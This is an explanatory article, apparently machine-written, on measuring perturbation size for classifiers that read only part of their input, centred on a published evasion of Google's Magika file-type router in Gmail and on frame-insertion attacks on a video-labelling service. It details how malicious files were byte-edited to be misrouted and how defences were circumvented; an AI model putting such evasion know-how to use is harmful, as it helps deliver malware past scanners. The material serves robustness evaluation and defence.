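# Measuring perturbation size for classifiers that read only part of their input

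## Background: partial reading and the usual measures of perturbation size

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "panda" for a photograph or "PDF" for an email attachment. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has edited so that a classifier mislabels it, although the correct label has not changed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, for photographs and handwritten digits. They took an image that a neural network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that made the network output that label. The search succeeded on every image they tried, and the changes were hardly visible.

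### Why evaluators report the size of the edit

Changing a classifier's output is trivial if there is no limit on the edit. An attacker could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a bus, and "bus" would then be the right answer. Most work on defences therefore permits only small changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. For an input $x$, a distance $D$ and a limit $\epsilon$, an edited input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $D(x,x') \le \epsilon$ and the classifier gets $x'$ wrong. This definition assumes that changes within the limit never alter the true label.

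A success rate also means little until one knows how much the attacker was free to change. With no limit, as Carlini and colleagues point out, any working attack should reach 100%. They therefore want evaluators to plot success against the permitted size of edit, the *perturbation budget*, or, for attacks without a budget, to report the mean or median size of edit that was needed. These correspond to two common definitions of robustness:

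$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big] \qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')\ne y} D(x,x')\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label, $L$ a loss that grows as the output gets worse, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over inputs. The left-hand expression is the worst damage possible within a fixed budget, and the right-hand one is the average distance to the nearest mistake. Evaluators usually can't compute either exactly, so they estimate them by running attacks. An attack that succeeds with an edit of size $d$ proves that the nearest mistake is at most $d$ away, but a better attack may find a closer one. Both expressions use the distance $D$, so the choice of distance directly affects the measured robustness.

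In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) observe that the usual reasons for keeping edits small come from images and text, where a person decides the true label and may notice heavy tampering. A malicious file is malicious because of what it does when it runs, so it remains malicious after a thousand changed bytes if it still does the same harm. The researchers still count changed bytes as a rough measure of how hard the attack was and to compare defences.

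### L0, L2, L-infinity and edit distance

Most papers measure perturbation size with one of three distances. For example, an attacker might change the brightness of four grey pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255, from (10, 200, 30, 90) to (10, 203, 26, 90). The differences are 0, 3, −4 and 0.

- L0 is the number of values that differ, here 2.
- L2 is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, here $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$.
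- L-infinity is the largest single difference, here 4.

L2 belongs to the family $\|v\|_p = (\sum_i |v_i|^p)^{1/p}$, where $v$ is the list of differences. L-infinity is the limit of this family as $p$ grows, and L0 is a count that shares the notation. The same edit can be small in one of these measures and large in another. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made an image-recognition network err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a step of 1 on the 255-point scale. That edit is about as small as possible in L-infinity, but its L0 size can be as large as the number of pixels in the image.

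L0 also depends on what one counts. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three colour values have changed. The L0 formula in *Foolbox* (2017), a Python library for robustness tests, counts differing elements of a vector, so the same pixel could count three times if the vector lists its colours separately. It helps to choose a *unit*, the smallest piece of input counted, such as a byte, a pixel, a video frame, or a token (a word or fragment of a word in a text model's input). The *change count* is then L0 in those units.

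None of the three distances depends on the size of the input. If the four pixels above are part of a 16-pixel image whose other twelve pixels are unchanged, L0, L2 and L-infinity are still 2, 5 and 4. Averages do depend on input size. Szegedy and colleagues reported distortion as $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2 / n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixels, 784 for their handwritten digits. In the toy example, the same edit gives 2.5 for the four-pixel image and 1.25 for the 16-pixel one. Two of the distances in *Foolbox* also divide by the number of elements. As long as the model reads every pixel, $n$ has only one sensible value and dividing by it does no harm.

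L2 and L-infinity are of little use for files, because byte values are mostly codes rather than quantities. Replacing the letter A (65) with B (66) is not a smaller edit than replacing it with Z (90). The remaining measure, the change count, compares files position by position, so it can overstate the number of edits. If an attacker inserts an X at the front of ABCDEF and drops the last letter to keep the length, the result is XABCDE. All six positions differ, although the attacker made two edits.

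*Edit distance* deals with this. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another, which is 2 for the example above. When all three operations are allowed, it is also called Levenshtein distance. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, prefer it for byte sequences because position-by-position measures cannot compare files of different lengths and give a large distance for a slightly shifted file. They also consider it a fair proxy for an attacker's effort, at least for attacks that modify a file in small steps, because the distance then grows roughly with the number of steps.

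A similar difficulty arises with images. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) note in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* that a tiny, barely noticeable rotation can produce a large distance under the L measures because nearly every pixel changes.

### What a threat model fixes

Besides the size of an edit, we also need to specify the attacker. A *threat model* is a description of the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the edits the attacker may make.

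An attacker may want the classifier to make any error, or to output one particular wrong label. In malware detection, the attacker usually succeeds only when the classifier labels a malicious file as harmless.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a *white-box attack* the attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and can calculate which changes push the output furthest towards an error. In a black-box setting the attacker lacks the parameters, but can send queries to the real system and learn from its answers, or use a *transfer attack*, preparing the edit on a substitute model and then trying it on the real one. Transfer works because separately trained models often share mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool one small network, and a smaller, related network got 20.3% of them wrong. Random noise of a larger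 average size caused the second network no errors. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume white-box access, on the grounds that a defence that survives it will also survive weaker attackers, while one that survives weaker attackers may not survive white-box access.

Jordan and colleagues define the whole threat model by the permitted edits, as a function that takes an input and returns the set of versions the attacker may submit. The set might contain every image within some L-infinity distance of the original, or every rotation up to a few degrees. For a file, it might contain every version that still opens and runs. Success rates are not comparable if they were measured over different sets or for different goals. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, makes the same point about attacks on such systems.

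According to Carlini and colleagues, research on adversarial examples commonly assumes that the attacker edits the model's input directly, pixel by pixel. This assumption often goes unstated, and it is harmless when a small image goes into the network whole. But in many deployed systems, the attacker edits a file, a video or a large photograph, and the model receives only a much smaller extract that the system takes from it.

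### Why systems read only part of an input

The units that can reach the classifier are the *read part* of the input, and the rest are the *unread part*. An edit in the unread part cannot affect the output unless it moves material into the read part.

Designers accept partial reading mostly to save time and memory. The reasoning is unusually well documented for Magika, Google's file-type classifier. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (*Magika*, 2024) wanted it to classify each file in under 10 milliseconds, including reading time, on a single CPU core without a GPU. They decided against giving the model longer or more numerous stretches of each file because this would use more resources and because jumping around in a large file (they mention files above 100 MB) is slow. Since the amount of input is fixed, the model's running time is the same for every file.

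Reading only part of a file saves memory. Their model represents each byte as a row of 257 numbers, one for each possible byte value and one for padding. The 1,536 bytes it reads take about 395,000 numbers, while a whole 3 MB file would take 771 million.

Many networks accept inputs of only one size, so a larger input must be shrunk first. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, cite the image networks VGG19 and ResNet, which expect 224 × 224 pixels.

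Partial reading commonly takes one of four forms:

- Fixed windows in a file. The first Magika model takes 512 bytes from the beginning, 512 from the middle and 512 from the end.
- Truncation after a limit, where the classifier keeps the start of the input and drops everything beyond a certain point. Simple file-type tools that look only at the first few bytes are an extreme case.
- Sampled video frames. A classifier that takes one frame per second from a ten-minute video recorded at 30 frames per second reads 600 frames out of 18,000.
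- Image downscaling. If a program shrinks a photograph of 1,120 × 1,120 pixels to 224 × 224 by copying one pixel from each block of 25, then 4% of the pixels determine everything the network receives.

Downscaling is the least obvious of these because the small picture looks like the whole photograph, even when most of the original went unread. Quiring and colleagues report that most scaling algorithms process only a small fraction of the pixels. *Area scaling* is an exception. It weights every pixel equally, so a classifier that uses it reads the whole image, though in blurred form.

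### Magika, and three changed bytes

Magika identifies a file's type, such as PDF, Windows program or JavaScript, from its content. File names are unreliable because a sender can drop or fake the extension. The type matters for security because thorough malware scanners specialise in particular kinds of file, such as documents or programs, and running all of them on every file would take too many resources. Google therefore uses Magika in Gmail and Google Drive to help send each file to a suitable scanner, and Fratantonio and colleagues put the volume at hundreds of billions of files a week. A mislabelled file may go to a scanner built for another type, a weakness that Nasr and colleagues exploited in a test against Gmail.

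The first version of Magika covered 113 types and reached an average F1 score of 99% on a test set of 1.2 million files. F1 combines precision, the share of files the tool labels as a type that really are that type, with recall, the share of files of that type that it finds. Magika's designers did not build it to withstand attack. Google released the code and the model publicly in early 2024. Version 1.0, described in Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), recognises more than 200 types.

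Suppose an attacker changes three bytes of a 3 MB file, all within the windows that the first Magika model reads. The change count is 3, which is 0.0001% of the file's 3,000,000 bytes and about 0.2% of the 1,536 bytes that the model read. The second percentage is roughly 2,000 times the first. (Nasr and colleagues make this comparison, but their figure of 0.00001% for the whole file would fit a 30 MB file.) Two evaluators could therefore report perturbations of 0.0001% and 0.2% for the same attack on the same file.

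## A worked case: the file-type classifier in Gmail

Nasr and colleagues presented their test of Gmail at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in 2025. They attacked the file-type classifier, Magika, on its own, sent a malicious file through Gmail, which relied on it, and then tried six defences, one of which Google deployed. Seven of the ten researchers had also helped build Magika. Their involvement gave the team the original test files and Google's cooperation, but it also means the evidence for the deployed defence comes largely from people with a stake in the system.

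### The pipeline and the attacker

Gmail examines attachments in stages. A quick scanner first looks for signatures, which are byte patterns typical of known malware. If it finds none, one or more routers, including Magika, identify the file's type. The file then goes to a scanner that specialises in that type.

Fratantonio and colleagues estimated that Magika sends Microsoft Office document scanners several million files a day that older type-detection methods would not have sent them. An attacker can exploit this routing, because a malicious PDF that Magika misclassifies as a Windows program bypasses the PDF scanner.

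Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker writes the malware without thinking about detection, then edits the finished file. An attacker who planned for the router from the start might find it easier to evade. The researchers still thought it realistic to separate the two steps, since writing malware and constructing adversarial examples take different skills. They also assumed that the signature scanner would not recognise the file, which is plausible for malware that nobody has used before.

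White-box access was a realistic assumption here, though it is usually a strong one, because Google had published Magika's parameters. The researchers suspected that Gmail was running the same model, so they sent several samples through Gmail and found that it behaved like the public version. Fratantonio and colleagues, who designed Magika, had warned that attackers could use the open model to find small edits that change its output, although they thought it might be hard to automate this and still produce files that open properly.

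The test set had 1,130 files, ten chosen at random from each of the 113 types that Magika then recognised. Every type counts equally, so a success rate on this set is an average over types and doesn't reflect the mix of files that Gmail receives, where a few types probably dominate. The files were probably harmless, because Fratantonio and colleagues had collected them from GitHub and from VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through many anti-virus engines, and had left out any VirusTotal file that an engine flagged. This matters little for an attack on the router, because Magika identifies a file's type and not its purpose. But the success rates measure only misrouting, not how often malware would reach an inbox.

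### Searching for the bytes to change

An attacker has to choose which bytes to change and their new values. Among the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads, there are 391,680 ways to change one byte and about 77 billion ways to change two, so trying every combination soon becomes impossible. Nasr and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for finding strings of text that alter a language model's behaviour when added to a request. Their version replaces existing bytes in the file instead of adding new ones.

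In each round of the search, a program calculates the gradient, which estimates how strongly a change at each position would affect the model's error. The program then tries replacement values at the most promising positions, runs the classifier on each candidate and keeps the one that brings the classifier closest to a wrong answer. Trying more candidates per round made the attack stronger, but the gains were small beyond about 8,000 candidates.

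The search changes one byte at a time and always takes the best immediate step, so it can miss a smaller set of changes that would also have worked. Its byte counts are therefore upper limits on the minimum number needed.

The researchers first measured the effect of edits without regard to whether the files would still open. Changing fewer than three bytes made Magika misclassify over half of the files. Changing five bytes raised that to 90%, and changing ten raised it to nearly all. The researchers explain that the edits are a tiny share of the whole file because "Magika only inspects a relatively small fraction of the bytes in the file". The edits change between 0.1% and 1% of the 1,536 bytes that the model receives, which the researchers consider ordinary for adversarial attacks. The tiny whole-file percentage is therefore not evidence that Magika is unusually fragile.

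### Keeping the file valid

Many of those edited files would have been useless to an attacker, because a careless edit can stop a file from working. An operating system often uses a file's first few bytes to choose which program should open it, and a PDF typically has to begin with a fixed marker. Many formats also record the sizes and locations of their parts, which the program needs to read the file, and some include a checksum, a number calculated from the contents and used to detect changes.

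The attacker is therefore limited to *editable positions*, the units that can change while the input remains valid and keeps its function. Nasr and colleagues call them blind spots. The name is a little confusing here because it refers to what the program that opens the file ignores, not the part the classifier leaves unread. The attack needs bytes that Magika reads and the opening program ignores, because changing a byte Magika ignores cannot affect the label, and changing one the opening program depends on may break the file.

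The researchers sort file formats into three classes:

- In formats with "full control", the real contents can start well after the beginning of the file. These are mostly archives, such as ZIP, and disk images. An attacker can typically change all of the first 2,048 bytes.
- "Parasite" formats have room for comments or extra descriptive data that the opening program skips. Most programs, documents and media files belong here, and typically at least 2,000 of the first 2,048 bytes can be made available.
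- Formats with "scattered blind spots" offer no single roomy area, only isolated places such as obsolete fields and descriptive text.

They conclude that an attacker can make room for more than 1,000 editable bytes among the first 2,048 in the vast majority of common binary formats. Magika's first window covers only the first 512 of those bytes, so this total doesn't show how many editable bytes fall inside the window. If a parasite format has 2,000 editable bytes, at most 48 of the 2,048 cannot be edited, so at least 464 of the first 512 can be. With only 1,000 editable bytes, all of them could lie beyond the window. An evaluator judging how much freedom an attacker has would want to count the editable positions inside the windows.

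The researchers then repeated the attack on PDF, ZIP, Word (DOCX), Excel (XLSX), ELF (programs for Linux), PNG and JavaScript files, this time keeping the files valid. They changed only material such as comments, names and text fields. With 13 changed bytes they succeeded on at least 90% of the files in every format, and with more changes they reached 100%. Office documents needed the most changes. The validity requirement evidently made the attack harder, since five bytes had been enough for 90% without it.

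The seven formats are less varied than they seem, because Word and Excel files are themselves ZIP archives with a particular internal structure. The sample also appears small. Nasr and colleagues state that they used the same 1,130 files in all experiments, which would mean ten files per format, so 90% would be nine files out of ten.

It is also unclear whether the figure of 13 counts changes from the original file. For each format, the researchers built a process that converts the original file into an equivalent version and lists the bytes that the search may change. The 13 bytes appear to be changes to that prepared version. If the preparation inserted or moved material, the distance from the original file to the final one would be larger, perhaps much larger. This may not matter to an attacker, but it matters when comparing the figure with results from other papers.

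The researchers ran the files from their Gmail demonstration in isolated environments and confirmed that they still behaved maliciously. They did not confirm this for the other files, so the claim that nothing important changed in those files depends on the researchers' understanding of the formats.

### One PDF sent through Gmail

Nasr and colleagues write in their abstract that changing 13 bytes evades Magika in 90% of cases and so allows them to send malware over Gmail. The 90% is the success rate against Magika alone. They describe one file that got past the whole mail system, which shows that the attack was possible but doesn't give a success rate against Gmail.

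The researchers chose a malicious PDF from VirusTotal that popular anti-virus scanners did not detect, so that Gmail's signature check would not stop it first. They changed bytes to mislead Magika, made further changes to mislead older signature-based type detectors, and removed the .pdf extension. Gmail delivered the message to a second account they controlled.

The attack needed a file with no extension because Gmail does not rely on Magika alone. When Nasr and colleagues tried to attach a file whose name ended in .exe, the Gmail interface blocked it at once. A malicious PDF that kept its extension seemed to go straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it. Magika's classification mattered only when the extension was missing. This is a serious limit on the attack, because a recipient's computer may be unable to open a file with no extension. Some systems identify files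 by their contents instead, and the PDF opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of the Linux operating system. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to put the extension back.

The delivered file combined all of these changes, so its success does not show how much each one contributed. To isolate Magika's part, an evaluator could send the same PDF without an extension or the changed bytes and check that Gmail catches it. The paper's overview of the attack gives this as the expected outcome, but its account of the demonstration does not include this comparison.

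The Gmail team gave permission in advance, and the researchers sent the file to nobody else. They have published the defence code but not the attack code, which universities can request. Google has since changed the production system, so the demonstration is evidence about Gmail before the change. Nasr and colleagues report that none of the paper's attacks still works on it. Magika remains in use, and Fratantonio and colleagues still list Gmail on its public project page among the services whose files it routes.

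### Making the production model different from the public one

Google can respond by running a private version of Magika in Gmail instead of the published model, which turns a white-box attack into a transfer attack.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who has Magika's public architecture and training code, can collect similar training data, and knows how the defence works except for its random choices and secrets. To train their own substitute models, they gathered 20 million files from VirusTotal and GitHub, imitating how Magika's designers had built their dataset.

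They first made substitutes by retraining the same design with a different random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Ten-byte edits prepared on one substitute worked on 35% of the files, compared with nearly all of them when the attacker had the production parameters.

The attacker can recover much of the loss by training more substitutes and looking for an edit that fools all of them. At each step, the search uses the average error over this *ensemble* of models instead of the error of one. An edit that exploits a peculiarity of one model will usually fail on the others, so the search tends to find edits that exploit what the models share. Even one additional substitute helped considerably, and with many, the attack succeeded almost as often as a direct attack on the production model.

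Edits prepared on a single substitute model transferred less often when the private model differed from the public one in architecture than when it differed only in seed. The researchers then gave the attacker an ensemble of models with different numbers and sizes of layers, keeping only those with at least 95% accuracy. The attacker's success rate rose again, though the researchers concluded that even an ensemble could not guarantee evasion if the defender had substantial computing resources.

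#### Secret reading positions

Since Magika reads only a small part of each file, a defender can also hide which part it reads. In the version the researchers tested, the private model still read 1,536 bytes in three stretches, but their starting points and lengths were secret and could differ from the public ones. For the substitutes, the starting points and lengths were random, with each stretch moved by up to a few hundred bytes in either direction.

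This interferes with a transfer attack because the private model may not read a byte that the attacker changed, or may receive it at a different position in its input. But after a shift of this size, the two models still read many of the same bytes. If the private model's first window starts 200 bytes later than the public model's, the windows share 312 of their 512 bytes.

The secret positions greatly reduced the success rate of an attacker with one substitute. The researchers then trained ensembles of up to 4,096 substitutes, each with its own randomly drawn positions, and the success rate rose above 90%. The attacker did not need to learn the secret positions, because an edit that works on thousands of different sets of positions is likely to work on the secret set too.

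Training that many models would be expensive, though perhaps less so than it sounds. Fratantonio and colleagues needed almost seven days to train the original Magika for 30 passes through the data on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, 4,096 models would take about 77 years on a single card. But accuracy was already very high after the first few passes, and with one pass per model the total would be about two and a half years, or roughly nine days on a hundred cards. This rough calculation suggests that secret positions would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded one, though Nasr and colleagues do not give the cost of their own ensemble.

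The attacker can also narrow down the secret positions. In an adaptive version of the attack, the researchers shifted the contents of files by various amounts, sent the files to the private model, and used its answers to work out which positions were likely. They then trained new substitutes on those candidates. This needed less computing than guessing at random, but more than a transfer attack on a model with no secret positions. It works because the private model reads every file in the same way, so the attacker can learn something from each answer about how it will read the next file. A system that chose new positions for every file would not leak information in quite the same way, but it would be a different defence from the one tested here.

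#### Training against attacks

Unlike the three changes so far, adversarial training generally lowers accuracy on ordinary files, which matters for a system of Gmail's size. The defender generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Nasr and colleagues tried this with edits of up to 5, 10 and 15 bytes.

| Largest edit used in training | Accuracy on unedited files |
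|---|---|
| none | 99% |
| 10 bytes | 97% |
| 15 bytes | below 90% |

The trained models resisted edits up to the size used in training, but the attack succeeded nearly every time with larger edits. The defender therefore has to choose a limit in advance and gets very little protection against an attacker who changes a few more bytes than that. Raising the limit causes more mistakes on ordinary files. If Gmail's mail resembled the test set, a loss of two percentage points in accuracy would mean two billion additional errors for every hundred billion files.

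The researchers treated this as a baseline and did not develop it further. It may have been weaker because they generated the training edits by attacking the public model, whereas adversarial training usually attacks the model being trained, whose weaknesses change as it learns. A more thorough version might have resisted more attacks, but it would probably still have reduced accuracy.

#### Making the gradients dissimilar

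In *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin studied the same problem for companies that run a large model on their servers and release a smaller, related model for phones. They found that adversarial examples prepared on the small model fooled the large one with up to 100% success. Their explanation is that the gradients of related models tend to point the same way, so a change that hurts one model also hurts the other. They proposed a defence, *similarity unpairing*, which trains the public model to have different gradients from the private one.

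Nasr and colleagues applied this to Magika. Starting from the private model $f_\theta$, they trained the public model $f_{\theta'}$ for a further ten passes to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{xe}(f_{\theta'}(x), y) + \lambda\, C_s(x, y, f_\theta, f_{\theta'})$$

The first term is the usual classification error on a file $x$ whose correct type is $y$. The second, $C_s$, measures how closely the two models' gradients align, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The public model stayed about as accurate as before, and edits prepared on it transferred less well.

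An attacker who knows about the method can start from the public model and use the same formula to train more variants with different gradients. With more variants, the attacker needed to change far fewer bytes to reach 90% success. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin had claimed only to reduce the added vulnerability, not to remove it. Google had also already published Magika's production parameters, so it would first need a new private model for the method to protect.

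### Encrypting the bytes that the model reads

The defence that Google deployed partly encrypts the 1,536 bytes with a secret key before the private model receives them, and the model learns to recognise file types from the encrypted bytes. An attacker can train a substitute in the same way but has to use a different key, so the substitute learns from quite different patterns. The aim is to make the two models' gradients dissimilar.

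The encryption uses AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), a common cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. Magika's input makes 96 such blocks. AES processes each block in several rounds, each of which substitutes bytes, rearranges them and mixes them together with material from the key. Full AES uses at least ten rounds, after which changing one bit of the input scrambles the whole block. A classifier could learn almost nothing from the result, because two nearly identical headers would look unrelated. Nasr and colleagues therefore used only one round, which in standard AES spreads a change in one byte over four bytes of its block and leaves some of the original pattern for the model to learn.

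The researchers also encrypted each block separately, so that the same 16 bytes produce the same result wherever they occur. Cryptographers normally avoid this because it reveals repetition, but the model depends on that repetition. Linking the blocks, so that each one affected the next, made the model much less useful. Using more rounds of encryption also reduced accuracy sharply. The deployed version adds less than a microsecond per file.

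To test the defence, the researchers gave the attacker an ensemble of 512 substitutes with different keys and random seeds. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of these successes may not have been due to the attack, since changing 50 bytes at random can also cause errors. The researchers concluded that access to the public model no longer gives an attacker any advantage.

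The attacker who reached 90% success with 13 bytes had the production parameters, but the 50-byte attacker did not. Part of the improvement between the two results therefore comes from making the model private, which on its own had already cut the success rate to 35% at ten bytes against a single substitute. The fairest comparison would use the same number of substitutes with and without encryption.

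The attacker was also somewhat weaker here than in the test of secret positions, with 512 substitutes instead of up to 4,096. The researchers don't describe trying to learn about the key by sending probe files, as they did for the positions. A proper AES key has far too many possible values to guess, which is a real advantage over a shift of a few hundred bytes. Still, the evidence would be stronger if the same attacker had been tested against both defences.

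#### Why white-box attacks remain possible

None of this protects against someone who obtains the private model and its key. They can pass any edited file through the same encryption and network, see exactly how the output changes, and keep the edits that help. The encryption makes gradients harder to calculate, but this search doesn't require them. Nasr and colleagues describe an attacker who picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best one in each round. They expect a direct attack on the target model to succeed more often than a transfer attack.

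Earlier work on putting secret keys in front of classifiers had the same limitation. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed such a scheme, assuming that the attacker cannot observe the output of the keyed step. The paper concedes that an attacker who could observe it could easily discover the key or train a differentiable replacement for the keyed step. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) applies a keyed transformation to images and considers attackers who have to guess the key or train a substitute with a key of their own. In these designs, as in Gmail's, the protection comes from what the attacker does not know, and the network behind the key may be as easy to fool as before.

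An attacker without the key could still experiment on the live system by sending many edited files and watching what happens to them. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a large enough budget could get past the defence this way. A leaked key would also be harder to replace than a leaked password, because the model has learned to read bytes encrypted with one particular key and a new key would require training a new model.

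## Finding out what the classifier reads

The attack on Magika could concentrate on 1,536 bytes per file because Google had published the code that selects them. Anyone evaluating a classifier of this kind needs the same information before measuring an edit, in the form of a *map* of the input positions from which data can reach the classifier. An evaluator can trace the map from the code if it is available, and otherwise has to edit inputs and observe how the output changes.

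### Tracing the code

You can trace a map by following one input from where the system receives it to where numbers enter the model, and noting every stage that drops something. In Magika, most of this processing happens in one short function, but Google has changed the function's rules since the first version.

For the first model, Fratantonio and colleagues removed whitespace (spaces, tabs and line breaks) from both ends of each file, then took the three windows, with the middle one from the exact centre. If a file was too short, they filled the gap with a padding number.

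Google's Python code has a later model, standard_v3_3, as its default and stops with an error if the configuration asks for a middle window. The source code of Google's *magika 1.1.0*, the version for the programming language Rust, follows the same procedure:

1. Read one block of bytes from the start of the file and one from the end.
2. Remove whitespace from the front of the first block and from the back of the last block.
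3. Keep up to a fixed number of bytes from the front of the first block and from the back of the last.
4. Fill any gap with the padding number.

The sizes come from a configuration file supplied with the model. Google's Rust code has settings for the beginning, the end and the block size, but none for the middle. According to the documentation of an independent Elixir port of standard_v3_3, blocks are up to 4,096 bytes, and the model receives 1,024 bytes from them at each end, or 2,048 in total. *akuna-infer 0.1.0*, another independent port, also sets the input length to 2,048. The Elixir port's numbers are probably right, because its output matched that of Google's Python tool on all 77 files in Magika's test collection. An evaluator should still check the configuration file of the copy under test.

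| Bytes the model receives | First model | standard_v3_3 |
|---|---|---|
| from the beginning | 512 | 1,024 |
| from the centre | 512 | none |
| from the end | 512 | 1,024 |
| in total | 1,536 | 2,048 |

The newer model, standard_v3_3, ignores the middle of a large file. In a 3 MB file, 2,991,808 of the 3,000,000 bytes lie outside the two blocks it reads and cannot affect its output unless an edit moves them into a block. An edit at the centre that fooled the first model would not affect the newer one. Nasr and colleagues attacked the first model, so their success rates may not hold for the newer one.

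Partial reading is not a problem with small files. The newer model receives all of a 1,500-byte file except any whitespace the program removes, and it receives 548 bytes twice because the two windows overlap.

#### Positions that depend on the content

Because of the whitespace rule, a fixed list of positions is not enough to identify the bytes the classifier reads. Suppose a long file starts with 100 spaces, followed by text. The first window of standard_v3_3 then covers bytes 101 to 1,124. If someone changes the first space to the letter A, there is no leading whitespace to remove, and the window covers bytes 1 to 1,024. This one-byte edit may change almost all of the 1,024 numbers in the first window, because the text shifts by 100 places and bytes 1,025 to 1,124 drop out. The evaluator therefore has to work out the read part twice, once for the original file and once for the edited one.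 The same was true of the first model, which also removed whitespace before selecting bytes.

Which bytes the classifier reads also depends on the file's length. Adding 1,000 bytes to the end of a file moves its centre, and so the first model's middle window, by 500 bytes. In both versions, the added bytes also push some of the original bytes out of the last window.

The model doesn't run on some files. If too few bytes remain in the first window after the program removes whitespace, Google's code only checks whether the first block is valid UTF-8, the most common text encoding, and returns a generic label for text or unknown data. The label then depends on a block of up to 4,096 bytes rather than the 2,048 the model would have received.

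Reading the code itself is safer than relying on its comments. According to a comment in Google's Python code, the program removes whitespace from both sides of a block if the file is no larger than one block. The code below the comment removes it from one side only. If a 500-byte file ends in ten line breaks, they reach the model through the first window, although a map based on the comment would list them as unread.

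#### Outdated maps and later stages

Version names are another source of error. Google's *Model card* (2024) calls the first model v1.0, but Magika 1.0, which Google announced in November 2025, is a much later version of the whole tool. According to *Magika Concepts*, a page of the project's documentation, the packages for different programming languages usually contain the latest model, but not always. Google's Rust package lets other programs read its model's name, so an evaluator can easily record it with the results.

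Bommarito (2026), in *MIMELENS*, seems to have used an outdated description of which bytes Magika reads. He compared his own file-type classifiers with Magika v1.1, which he describes as reading three windows of 512 bytes. He says that when Magika receives an isolated 4 KB piece of a file, the windows fall on three slices of that piece. If his copy worked like Google's 1.1.0 code, it had no middle window and read 1,024 bytes from each end of the piece. This would affect his explanation of his accuracy figures, but not the figures themselves.

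The tracing has to continue right up to the network, as Bommarito's models show. They all receive the same 4 KB of a file but can process only 1,022 tokens of it. In one model each token is a single byte, so it reads the first 1,022 bytes, or 25%. Two others combine common sequences of bytes into longer tokens and read about 1,765 bytes (43%) and 2,134 bytes (52%) on average. For these two, the cut-off depends on how the bytes of each file combine.

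These limits also showed when Bommarito sent files over a network in small packets. The single-byte model identified 85.5% of files from the first packet, which held 1,448 bytes, and gained nothing from further packets. The model that reads about 1,765 bytes improved from 80.9% to 82.1% with three packets.

An evaluator who can run the code can do an even better check by comparing what the model receives for the original and the edited file. Magika's selection function produces a list of 2,048 numbers, which is the model's only input. If both files produce the same list, the model's output has to be the same. Google's own tests similarly compare the lists with stored examples.

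### Difference tests

An evaluator without access to the code can use *difference tests*, which compare a system's outputs for two inputs that differ only in chosen positions. Two studies of Google's Cloud Video Intelligence service are good examples. The service returned the points where one scene, or *shot*, changed to the next, along with labels for each shot and for the whole video.

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, inserted a picture into three sample videos once every two seconds, or one frame in 50 at 25 frames per second. They used pictures of a car, a building, a plate of food and a laptop, and each time the service labelled the video as if it contained only that picture. With one picture per second, all the shot labels changed as well. These results suggested that the service skipped most frames.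 But the pictures had to go "in appropriate places", and the study did not determine where those places were.

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) did this in further tests the following month, reported in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*. They first checked whether the service was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, by submitting one video several times. The labels, confidence scores and shot changes were identical each time. If the output had varied by itself, they would have needed many repetitions to attribute a later difference to their edit.

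This check can miss randomness, because a service that stores its answers, or uses a file's contents to choose random positions, would also give identical results for identical files. Repeating the test with copies that differ trivially helps catch this. Here, the regular pattern in the later tests makes hidden randomness unlikely.

Next, the researchers made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same picture of a building. The service returned only labels related to buildings. They then made one edited version for each frame position within a second. They replaced the first frame of every second with a picture of a car in the first version, the second frame in the next, and so on.

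When the car was in the first frame, every label was about cars, but at any other position all the labels were still about buildings. The researchers got the same result with videos of different content, length, frame rate, quality and compression, and the shot labels followed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the service produced its labels from only the first frame of each second.

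A one-minute video at 25 frames per second has 1,500 frames. Replacing 60 of them, or 1 in 25, replaced everything the service used to produce its labels. The study also includes the reverse test, which found that the service gives two videos the same labels if they share only the first frame of each second. This strongly supports the map, because the other 24 frames in each second could all change without affecting the labels.

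The researchers then looked for weaker edits that would still work:

- One picture every two seconds was still enough to determine the labels for the whole video, although it replaced only half of the frames that the service read. At lower rates, some videos received a mixture of labels.
- A blend of 75% original frame and 25% inserted picture also produced only the labels of the inserted picture.
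- Random black and white specks on 5% of the pixels in the frames that the service read led to entirely irrelevant labels.

#### Random frame replacement

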